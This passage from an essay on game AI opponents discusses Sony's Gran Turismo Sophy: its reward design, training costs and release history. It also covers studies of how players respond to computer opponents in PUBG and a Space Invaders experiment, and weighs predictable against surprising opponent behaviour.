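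Sophy's remaining weaknesses were mostly strategic. It overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving its rival enough room to pass it again. It also fought to overtake drivers who were about to serve a penalty, when it could have waited for them to slow down. This was partly because its training discounted later rewards. Sophy acted ten times a second, and each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds away kept 35 percent of its value and one a minute away only 0.2 percent. Another referee similarly objected to an early draft that the reward for passing covered too short a time for Sophy to learn the value of following a rival.

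Each attempt to correct such a fault took a lot of time and hardware, because Gran Turismo ran only in real time and only on PlayStations. Training a policy that could drive in traffic took 21 consoles running for 7 to 12 days. Choosing a policy and test driving came after that.

### From champion to everyday opponent

Players at home needed an opponent they could enjoy racing on their own consoles. According to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year*, the neural network had to fit on a PlayStation 5 and run in real time. Sony and the game's studio, Polyphony Digital, tested many formats before releasing a mode called Race Together, for which they chose the cars and tracks. Limiting the situations an opponent faces is another way to keep it within bounds, since it can't misbehave in the ones that are excluded.

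Sony then widened Sophy's use. Sony AI (2023) announced a full release, Sophy 2.0, for PlayStation 5 players of Gran Turismo 7 that November. Version 2.1, released in March 2025, let players include Sophy in races they set up themselves. In December 2025, version 3.0 became the only opponent in a paid set of 50 races, some based on 24-hour events. Gran Turismo's *Paid DLC "Power Pack"* (2025) lists the set at $29.99. PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 update 1.69 available today* (2026) reports further changes to it in April 2026.

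Sophy had still not replaced the older drivers everywhere. One player in the forum thread *GT7 June 2026 Update Discussion* wanted Sophy on more tracks and no longer enjoyed racing the regular AI, whose fast cars got stuck behind slow ones. This is only one player's opinion, but a scripted driver might well have this fault, and Sophy's reward for passing was meant to prevent it.

Researchers have continued to adjust how they penalise collisions. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) combines a fixed penalty for any contact with one that grows with the difference in speed. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which tests rewards written by a program, lists the parts of the standard Sophy reward for comparison, including a fixed collision penalty and a complex one "that tries to determine collision fault". Sony's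 researchers were evidently still trying to determine fault, but they kept the simpler penalty as well. The program's rewards mostly covered the same things as Sony's: progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing.

### What do players respond to?

Making an opponent behave well is worthwhile only if players care whether it does. There is little evidence on what players want from an opponent, and two studies that measured players' reactions looked at different things.

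In PUBG: Battlegrounds, dozens of players compete on one map to survive the longest. By 2020 newcomers kept losing to experienced players, so the developers began adding computer opponents to some matches that played slightly worse than the average person. Players knew that some opponents were programs but couldn't tell which. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026) reports that people then spent about 50 percent more time in the game, and that team play rose by about 28 percent. The researchers think that easier wins gave players the confidence to join their friends.

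This change was tested on players of a real game, which makes the result more useful than one from a laboratory. But 2020 was also the year of the first pandemic lockdowns, when many people had more time to play and fewer ways to see friends. The estimated effect therefore depends on how well the researchers separated the influence of the new opponents from everything else that changed. The result also comes from only one game, and playing time is an imperfect measure of enjoyment, since people may keep playing just because they want one more win.

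The opponents' main quality was that players could beat them. The study did not compare scripted opponents with learned ones, or predictable ones with surprising ones. We also can't tell whether players would have gained as much confidence if the programs they beat had been labelled as programs.

Wood's Space Invaders experiment did compare methods. Students and staff at Durham played more than 300 games online without knowing which of six methods controlled the aliens, then rated the aliens' intelligence and how much fun the game was. Wood expected that more complex methods would seem more intelligent. They did not:

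| Method, from simplest to most complex in Wood's view | Rank for perceived intelligence (1 is highest) |
|---|---|
| Movement script | 4 |
| Flock with a scuttling movement | 5 |
| Flock based on Reynolds's rules | 2 |
| State machine | 3 |
| Fuzzy state machine, which can mix several states | 1 |
| Neural network | 6 |

The neural network came last partly because Wood had it start each game with random settings. It moved erratically until it had learned something, so players were mostly rating a network with little training, and the result is weak evidence about trained networks. The result does show that players give an opponent no credit for using a sophisticated method if its behaviour looks aimless.

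Wood also found that players had more fun when they thought the aliens were intelligent. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, but it was calculated from average ratings, which hide most of the differences between individual players. Within each method, the correlation between individual ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.52. Squaring these numbers shows that only about 6 to 27 percent of the variation in fun goes along with perceived intelligence.

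Even that link may run the other way, since people who are enjoying a game may rate the aliens generously. The ratings came from only 56 usernames, so many were from the same people. Players also have few signs of intelligence to notice in two-dimensional aliens that can only move and shoot.

### Predictable limits and surprising play

The practical case for predictable opponents is strong. A tester can repeat a fault, a designer can find the line that caused it, and a player who loses can work out why. Wood concluded that studios should care about how the result looks and avoid any technique whose results they can't guarantee. This is still sensible advice for small studios, because few have 21 consoles to run for weeks and a committee to judge the results.

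An opponent that never surprises anyone soon becomes dull, and players can keep exploiting a fixed script. Players can also learn from surprises. Emily Jones, a leading Gran Turismo driver, noticed that Sophy braked earlier than she did for one corner, left it faster and beat her to the next, so she decided to copy it. Another driver, Valerio Gallo, improved his best time on one track from 114.466 to 114.181 seconds after racing against a recording of Sophy's lap, although some of the improvement may have come from practice.

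These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because players rarely want every part of an opponent to be equally predictable. A racing driver may be delighted when an opponent takes an unexpected line through a corner, but furious at an unexpected shove. Sony's researchers let their AI learn its own lines and used most of their penalties, judges and test drivers to curb shoving. Similarly, the addicts in Oblivion could have found many odd ways to get skooma without spoiling the game, as long as the merchant was still alive when the player arrived.

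This division suits "fun" opponents better than "good" ones, since an opponent built only to win should be free to use anything the rules allow. Sweetser and Wiles expected emergent behaviour to need more tuning at first and less work later, but a learned driver must be tested again after every change. A studio should probably accept that extra work where players will notice surprising behaviour, such as in a duel for first place, and use a script for the merchant.
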